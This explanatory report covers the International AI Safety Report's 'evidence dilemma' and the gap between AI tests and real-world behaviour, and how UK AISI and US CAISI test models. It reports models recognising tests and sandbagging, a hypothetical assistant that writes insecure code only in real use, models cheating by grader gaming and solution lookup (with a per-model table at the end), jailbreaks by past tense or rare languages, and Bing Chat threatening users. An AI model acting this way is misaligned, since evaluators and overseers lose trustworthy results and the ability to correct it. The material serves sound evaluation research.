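# The International AI Safety Report and government AI institutes on the gap between AI tests and real-world behaviour

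## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is the "evidence dilemma"?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Companies and governments test AI models before release and base important decisions on the results, but the results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The Report calls this the evaluation gap. Governments therefore face what the Report calls the evidence dilemma, in which they can either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

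### Origins, authors and independence

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China Daily reports that twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. The nations present also agreed to support a shared scientific report. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts.

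Yearly editions of the *International AI Safety Report* proved too infrequent to keep up with AI, so shorter Key Updates were added. The first, on new capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. It is narrower than the first, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. This narrower scope was meant to complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI rather than repeat it.

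The writers recommend no policies. It is fair to question their independence, because the UK government started the process, owns the copyright and supplies part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. (Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, supplies the rest.) Bengio wrote in 2024 that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence", and both full editions state that the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Panel members who still disagreed with the interim version could have their objections printed in it. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta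 and Microsoft reviewed both full editions.

These assurances come from the people who made the Report, but they are consistent with the contributor lists, which place the institute's staff in the secretariat and not among the writers. A lesser concern is that the Report and the institute are not fully independent sources when both describe AI testing as immature, because the writers cite the institute's work and the institute helps to run the Report.

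Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce represented the United States in 2025 on a panel with members from 30 countries. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) list 29 nominating countries, and the United States is the only country from the earlier list that is missing. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the US government disliked the text or was pulling back from international agreements. In September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), 20 countries used the UN General Assembly to ask for stronger oversight while the United States rejected any push to regulate, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it. Researchers from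 Stanford, MIT and Princeton stayed in the writing group, so the Report lost more political backing than expertise.

### Two government institutes and three kinds of test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed its name and narrowed its remit to threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit did not cover bias or freedom of speech.

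Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate to serve as industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable national-security risks, and assess both American and foreign AI systems.

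Three terms recur in these bodies' publications. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The AIME benchmark consists of problems from a mathematics competition for elite students, and the score is the share of answers a model gets right. In an *agent evaluation*, the model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. A typical one gives the model a software project with a known bug and checks whether the code works after the model has edited it. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from such tasks, and the best score on it rose from 2% in October 2023 to 42% by the time the 2025 International AI Safety Report was finished. A *pre-release test* is a test of any kind run before the model is released to the public. The UK and US institutes jointly ran one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

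### The dilemma as the 2025 edition states it

AI capabilities sometimes advance rapidly and unexpectedly, so risks can emerge suddenly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives the example of cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more valuable preparation becomes. But as long as the evidence is incomplete, officials cannot know whether the risk will emerge or whether it already has.

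Measures taken early may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if the leap is sudden enough.

The 2025 edition illustrated the dilemma before it was even published. Work on the text ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note about them. o3 scored higher than every earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, it reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Part of the gain seemed to come from letting the model use more computing power on each problem, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that the cost of doing so could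 fall.

That January, o3's test scores were public, but officials had no public information on how it handled open-ended tasks or on its effects in the world, because OpenAI had not released it. Earlier gains in programming and science had brought more evidence of risks from hacking and biological weapons, which gave some reason to expect the same again. Bengio wrote that nothing available could confirm or rule out major new risks. Officials could either demand new safeguards based on test scores alone or wait for evidence from actual use, which would come only after o3's public release in April 2025.

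Bengio drew no policy conclusion from this. He told readers to keep the advance in mind when reading the document's other risk assessments, and he called for urgent research. The episode is strong evidence that expert reviews go out of date quickly, but much weaker evidence of danger. A sceptic could read the same note as a case for patience, since it reports a jump in scores and no known harm.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

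Bengio and colleagues keep the dilemma in the 2026 report but explain it differently. In 2025 they attributed it mainly to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. In 2026 they give equal weight to how slowly evidence emerges, which they trace to two sources. First, researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will do, explain its outputs or measure its dangerous abilities. Second, developers hold information about training data, safety problems and internal tests that outsiders never see. Commercial pressure and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, because even when the evidence exists, companies may lack the incentive to act on it and governments may lack the coordination.

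If the dilemma exists partly because companies keep evidence to themselves, and not only because AI advances quickly, governments can do more than slow AI down or act faster themselves. They can reduce the dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence, even before anyone has settled how dangerous AI is.

The 2026 report also appears to see more risk in acting early than the 2025 report did. The 2025 report warned of measures that might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while the 2026 report warns of entrenching "ineffective or even harmful" ones. It gives an example, though it uses it to make a point about the pace of legislation. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

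### Early warnings and if-then commitments

The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that early-warning systems and risk management frameworks, which companies and governments are developing, may reduce the dilemma. The best-known tool is the *if-then commitment*, in which a developer states in advance which protections must be in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. One company, for example, committed to several layers of defence against misuse as soon as tests show that a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People can support such a commitment without agreeing now on whether such a model will exist, as long as they agree on what would count as a sign of it.

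Other frameworks require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. One format is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aerospace and railway companies already write them. A developer who cannot show safety does not release the model, whereas under a plain if-then commitment, a developer carries on unless it finds signs of danger.

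Practice in 2025 fell somewhere between the two. Several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, even though the tests had not shown that they would.

It is uncertain how far any of this eases the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model crosses one. Most are voluntary, and evidence that they work in practice is limited. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A more basic difficulty is that the trigger for an if-then commitment is usually a test result. Such commitments shift the dilemma from lawmakers to AI labs, and if the test misses the relevant ability, the protections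 never come into force.

### The dispute over acting on thin evidence

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became prominent in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these and similar statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to argue against them.

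The people they quote want different things. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing rules alone until researchers understand the *marginal risk* of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the forecasts themselves. They argue that putting a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the forecasts. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a milder position and ask for a high standard of evidence where a policy is "highly committal", so they want stronger evidence for more demanding measures.

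Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that acts only on it will systematically neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study than harms that are easy to measure. A clean record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

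Casper and colleagues also argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who asked for "reasonably positive evidence" when testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, place the quote beside one from the Lofgren letter, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also point out that five members of Bommasani's group, including a Meta vice president, had industry affiliations that the group's article did not disclose.

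The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that any particular demand is an abuse. The case against smoking was already substantial by 1965, while the evidence on the gravest AI risks is thin. The Challenger comparison also only partly fits, since engineers had safety warnings and neglected them, which is a different failure from having no evidence to act on. The point about disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the companies that would face regulation control most of the relevant facts, waiting for evidence means waiting for them to supply it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US AI policy, describes a related hazard called *information capture*, in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

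Casper and colleagues' proposal is modest. They want regulators to start by making AI risks easier to identify and study, and they list 15 goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, comes from the other side of the debate but makes a similar proposal. It recommends "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited and AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Bommasani's group also called for evaluation and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either. Both camps are represented on the International AI Safety Report, with Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. This may be one reason why the Report describes the dilemma without resolving it.

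Not everyone in government still argues about whether there is enough evidence to justify AI policy. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre, saying that there was no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination to justify a policy. By June 2026 Helberg was a US under secretary of state, and Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", an objection that no longer depends on evidence.

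People who still argue about evidence disagree mainly about whether to take costly measures, such as holding back a model, against a severe harm that nobody has yet observed. Reporting rules do not settle this, and Bengio and colleagues consider the newest ones too recent to judge. For now, the decision depends largely on what tests can show before a model is released.

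## Why does the Report say that benchmarks and pre-release tests fall short?

The Report criticized AI testing before it had a name for the problem. The January 2025 edition says that assessments of AI risk rely mainly on "spot checks", in which evaluators try a model in a set of specific situations and record what it does. These checks can reveal hazards before release, but they often miss hazards and can make a model look more or less capable than it is, because test conditions differ from the real world. The edition calls model testing a necessary first step but not a sufficient one. To estimate risk from a score, an evaluator has to assume how people will use the model, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to do this with confidence. For instance, a model that passes the bar exam for lawyers may not be able to write an effective legal brief.

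The October 2025 Key Update gave figures for what Bengio described as "a gap between benchmark performance and real-world effectiveness". The best models could by then solve International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level and more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They did much worse in simulations of ordinary office work. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated small software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer-service simulation. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

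The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 calls this problem the "evaluation gap", but uses the term in two slightly different senses. Its chapter on capabilities says that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice. Its executive summary says that tests do not reliably predict "real-world utility or risk", which covers underestimates as well as overestimates. The broader sense is better, because missing a dangerous ability is at least as serious as overstating a model's usefulness.

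### Tests that measure something else

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning the question was designed to require. Small changes to the questions can expose this. Bengio cites a finding that the scores of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, fell by as much as 65% on some tests when researchers rephrased the questions. Adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can also make a model much less accurate.

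Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of more than 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

Dangerous abilities are even harder to measure, because the most direct test might require the model to do part of the dangerous work, such as a step in developing a weapon. Evaluators often use a safer substitute, such as a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In one study, models did better on this test than 94% of the experts who took it. But researchers still disagree about whether such models would substantially help a realistic attacker, who would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

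### Saturation and contamination

Even a well-designed benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. It is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. By late 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Once scores are near the maximum, a much better model can score only slightly higher than its predecessor, and the differences between models come down to a few questions, some of which may have wrong answers in the key. If the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, that ability can keep growing while the score barely rises.

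Writing a harder test, the usual response, helps only for a limited time. Models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but by August 2025 the best models answered about 26% correctly.

Data contamination also inflates scores. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model may then reproduce a memorised answer to a problem it could not have solved. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not track or disclose how far their training data overlaps with the tests, so outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation.

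One analysis of SWE-bench Verified found that models' text had a word-for-word overlap of up to 35% with the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. This is good evidence of memorisation, but it does not show how much memorisation raised the models' scores. Bengio compares this finding with results from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark designed to limit contamination. Without external tools, the top reasoning model solved 53% of its medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two benchmarks contain different problems and LiveCodeBench Pro may simply be harder.

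### Good scores and bad behaviour

The second limitation in the 2026 edition is that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves with real users. Bengio and colleagues support this with a 2025 preprint by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers trained five language models to respond more warmly, then compared the warm versions with the originals. In their instructions for warmth, they asked for empathy, reassurance and an informal style but required every factual detail to stay the same, so the training was not meant to teach the models anything false.

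The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in the version *Nature* published in April 2026, reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. For example, a model that had been wrong 10% of the time would be wrong 20% to 40% of the time. The errors included promoting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice, and the problem was worse when users expressed vulnerability. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs. Yet the warm and original models scored similarly on standard benchmarks.

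The study shows that a developer can change a chatbot's personality, check the usual benchmarks, see nothing wrong and release a much less reliable product. It does not quite show what Bengio and colleagues infer, that some harms "surface only during deployment". The errors appeared in controlled experiments on models that had not been released to anyone, so a pre-release test can catch this failure if somebody thinks to run it.

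The Report's medical example is closer to actual use. Bhimani and colleagues (2025) examined what the Report describes as more than 300,000 real healthcare interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. The Report does not give the rate of these responses, which could be a few in 300,000 or a few thousand, so the example does not show how dangerous the models were.

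The third example concerns usefulness. In a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers worked on large, complex projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them more productive.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about programming in general. The trial was small, it tested tools from early 2025, and people who know a project well may have the least to gain from assistance. Bengio contrasts the trial with large workplace experiments in which programmers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks and less experienced programmers benefited most. The programmers' mistaken belief is arguably more important than the 19% figure, because if experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, developers and governments cannot close the evaluation gap just by asking users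 how well a model works.

Rein, a co-author of the trial, published a follow-up in August 2025 that helps to explain the result. An AI agent could write working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and general quality before a real project could use it. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench check only whether the code works. Readers who see only one headline number can also miss how unreliable an agent is. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person just over two hours, but they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 25 minutes.

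### Failures that nobody thought to test

The third limitation is that no set of tests can anticipate every way a model may fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some researchers got past this training by putting a request in the past tense, and others by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Agents also fail for more mundane reasons: a pop-up advertisement on a website can be enough to stop them from completing a task.

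Rare failures are hard to find even when evaluators know what to look for. A model that fails once in every 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests. It would fail about 100 times in a million uses, and popular models get far more use than that.

Evaluators can search for a model's weaknesses more cleverly through *red-teaming*, in which people or automated systems attack the model and adapt their attacks to its responses. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Bengio also noted in 2025 that some companies had given evaluators only several days with a new model before its release.

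No product can be tested in every situation it might face. Car engineers can still reason from the crashes they have staged to those they have not, because they understand how a car's structure absorbs an impact. AI researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to an output, so they have much less basis for assuming that good behaviour in one situation will carry over to another, and must rely more on the tests themselves.

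### Why the gap runs both ways

Contamination and narrow scoring make a model look more useful than it is. In tests for dangerous abilities, the more worrying error is a score that is too low. A model's performance depends on the wording of the request and the examples in the test, and it may improve with more computing power, so a low score may reflect a poor test. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

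A newer reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. The Report's wording on this became stronger within a few months. In October 2025, Bengio wrote that a small number of studies had documented models identifying tests and producing outputs that misled evaluators. By February 2026, the Report stated that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests" and that reliable testing before release had become harder. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release. Researchers call this *sandbagging*.

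Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues explain in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) why this undermines testing in general. Any test relies on the assumption that behaviour during the test is informative about behaviour afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke that assumption with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The problem can arise without consciousness or even deliberate planning. In one experiment, researchers checked the replication rates of digital organisms during particular episodes to weed out the fast replicators, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly except in those episodes.

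Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI coding assistant. Before testing, its developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would deliberately write code with security holes. The developer runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant only if it passes them all. Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it is being tested. Its chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. An aligned assistant always passes. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000, which looks reassuring.

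Now suppose that a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use and writes insecure code only in real use. It would pass all 1,000 tests, as an aligned assistant would, so passing leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%. Another million tests of the same kind would not change that.

The numbers are invented, and current models fall somewhere between the two cases. Kovařík and colleagues knew of no case in which significant harm had resulted from an AI system deceiving its testers. Most of the evidence for sandbagging comes from laboratory experiments, some of which gave the model an explicit reason to score badly. The example still shows that the value of a thousand clean results depends almost entirely on an assumption that those results can't be used to check.

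The same model may be less useful than its coding scores suggest and more dangerous than its safety tests suggest. An official who discounts every score because benchmarks overstate ability would judge the model's usefulness more accurately but underestimate its danger even more.

### Would more realistic benchmarks help?

If tests fall short because they do not resemble real work, one remedy is to test models on real work. Bengio and colleagues point to several new benchmarks that do this, including the Remote Labor Index. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

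In late 2025, models were scoring over 90% on exam questions, but the index, a realistic benchmark, suggested that they were much less able to replace a freelancer than those scores implied.

Even a high score on such a benchmark would not close the gap in practice. If an agent's work were good enough on half of the projects, a client would still need somebody to check which half. Success at freelance work also reveals little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack or would behave differently when observed, although tests that closely resemble real use should be harder for a model to recognise.

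Realistic benchmarks also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents that could manage two-hour tasks would manage 16-hour tasks 21 months later. The 2.5% from October 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do today, and a set of projects that nearly every agent fails at first could become too easy within a few years. Replacing such a benchmark repeatedly is expensive, because real projects take more time and money to collect and judge than exam questions.

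## How do government institutes test AI models, and what have they found wrong with their own tests?

The UK institute, AISI, built *Inspect*, a framework for writing, running and scoring evaluations of AI models, and released it as open source in May 2024. The US institute also uses it, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

### One question from start to score

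AISI's *Tutorial* for the software includes a test with a single question. The *dataset* contains the question "What is the capital of Australia?", an instruction to reply with only the answer or write NEED_HINT to get help, the correct answer (Canberra), and a hint that the city is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C. The *solver*, the part of the program that sets out the steps, sends the question to the model. If the model replies NEED_HINT, the solver adds the hint to the conversation and calls the model again. The *scorer* then compares the final reply with "Canberra" and marks it right or wrong. Inspect saves the question, messages, score, timing and settings in a log.

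An agent evaluation has the same parts, but the model takes several steps before it answers. In the tutorial's *capture-the-flag* task, the model must find the flag, a string of characters hidden on a Linux computer. It chooses a command, runs it, reads the result and repeats. The commands run in a *sandbox*, a computing environment isolated from the evaluator's own systems. The model gets three attempts at an answer and 30 messages in all, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.

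Shared software makes a test repeatable. Another institute can run the same file on a different model, with the same tools, limits and scoring, and then check the log. But neither the software nor repeated runs can fix a badly chosen task. In the Australian example, a model that needs the hint gets the same mark as one that knew the answer, and neither result shows whether the model knows any other capital.

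Evaluators who use the same software can still choose different settings. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff found no clear preferred set-up in the benchmark's documentation, so they worked out the difference from transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

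### What AISI claimed for its tests in 2024

In October 2024, after about a year of testing models, AISI set out its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The paper describes the science as "too nascent" for an evaluator to certify that a system is safe. It also warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, because these tests do not mirror real use, automatic graders make mistakes, and a model might do better with more preparation. AISI wanted to read automated results alongside those from two slower methods. Experts probe a model at length, and researchers run *uplift studies*, which measure whether people do a task better with AI than with existing tools such as internet search.

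AISI arranged its methods in three tiers. Tier 1 consists of automated tests across many areas and takes a few days. Tier 2 adds manual work, including new attacks on the model's safeguards and some probing by experts, and takes one to two weeks. Tier 3 can take several weeks and involves full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

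This saves time when a release is close, but the whole scheme then depends on the least intensive tests. If Tier 1 misses a dangerous ability, nobody orders the further work that might have found it. AISI recognised this problem and left open how far lower-tier results can substitute for higher-tier ones.

It also did not settle how fully a test can reveal what a model can do. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show the full extent of an ability, for example by rewording instructions, adding software tools, training the model further or removing its safeguards. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated person could. Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test, so AISI uses separate tasks for refining and testing.

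Two joint tests in late 2024, when CAISI was still called US AISI, came with similar caveats. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls its findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. The upgraded Claude solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). In the accompanying technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tell readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model is safe or fit for release. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so they may have underestimated what the model could do.

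In the other joint test, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the version of o1 tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their set-up to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. o1 solved 45% of the US institute's cybersecurity challenges, 10 percentage points more than the best comparison model, but only 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level ones, 10 points fewer than the best comparison model. Either result alone could easily have misled an official about how o1's hacking ability compared with that of other models.

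### How a token budget can hide an ability

The institutes were right to worry that their tests allowed models too few *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. Evaluators usually set a *token budget*, a limit on how many tokens a model may read and produce on a task. Until recently this limit did little harm, because models tended to get stuck early and gained little from a larger budget.

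AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that recent models could now make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

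Each doubling of AISI's token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points. The model would succeed about 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens, and getting from 30% to 35% would take almost another 50 million. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, a single run costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but repeating many tasks many times makes testing expensive.

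AISI's researchers then checked whether the effect extended beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions, and could revise and resubmit its answer in both. In one condition, it learned after every submission whether the answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), while in the other it learned only that the evaluator had saved the answer. Adding existing data from two hacking evaluations brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven.

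The gains from larger token budgets varied widely by task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from summer 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

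A test can produce a *false negative*, a result that wrongly suggests an ability is missing, if the model's token budget is too small. In The Last Ones, a simulated computer network that AISI uses for hacking tests, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who gave each model only 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded a failure for every model, including any that could have finished with a larger budget. An if-then commitment that depended on this test would not take effect, even though an attacker could pay for more tokens.

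Counting completed steps, as AISI does, makes this mistake less likely because it shows the evaluator how far the model got. But the problem is systematic. On the hacking and software tasks AISI examined, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, here the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, it is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the larger budget, so the growth in time horizon across models released over the preceding year is about 60% steeper with that budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute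 finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. If those rates continued, the time horizon would grow eightfold in four to five months with the larger budget and in roughly seven to nine months with the smaller one.

The direction of the effect is well supported, but these doubling times are less certain. They come from models released over about a year and one kind of task, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks. The models in the hacking tests also got feedback on whether they had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since attackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but in many other jobs nobody immediately confirms that an answer is correct. Tests with a large budget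 and such feedback could make a model look more useful in those jobs than it is.

AISI now tests models with several budgets and reports how performance changes across them. A single score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator discloses the budget, and AISI notes that not all evaluators do so consistently.

### Cheating on tests

Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published in December 2025, describes what Hamin and Edelman found in CAISI's old test records. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, so that success no longer shows the intended ability. The model's motives do not matter. It may find the solution somewhere it was not supposed to look (*solution contamination*) or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task (*grader gaming*).

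CAISI found that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and in about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws.

The averages are small, but models differ widely. CAISI gave five models one attempt each at 498 SWE-bench tasks and found seven successes due to cheating, five of them by OpenAI's o4-mini. This could have raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point, enough to change its rank among closely matched models. Cheating can change scores more in a small benchmark. The CVE-Bench data covered only 15 tasks, so cheating on one could add almost 7 points to a model's score. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that cheats. CAISI's *Background*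 to these findings cites a bigger effect at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. When Scale AI's researchers blocked access to a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

Failed attempts were much more common. In one CAISI analysis, all 14 models tried to guess the secret flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

AISI counted attempts, whether or not they worked, in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). It defined cheating as taking a shortcut that was outside the scope of the task or against its rules. An AI monitor read the records of capture-the-flag tests, and AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. Every model attempted to cheat, although nobody had prompted any of them to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*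 gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
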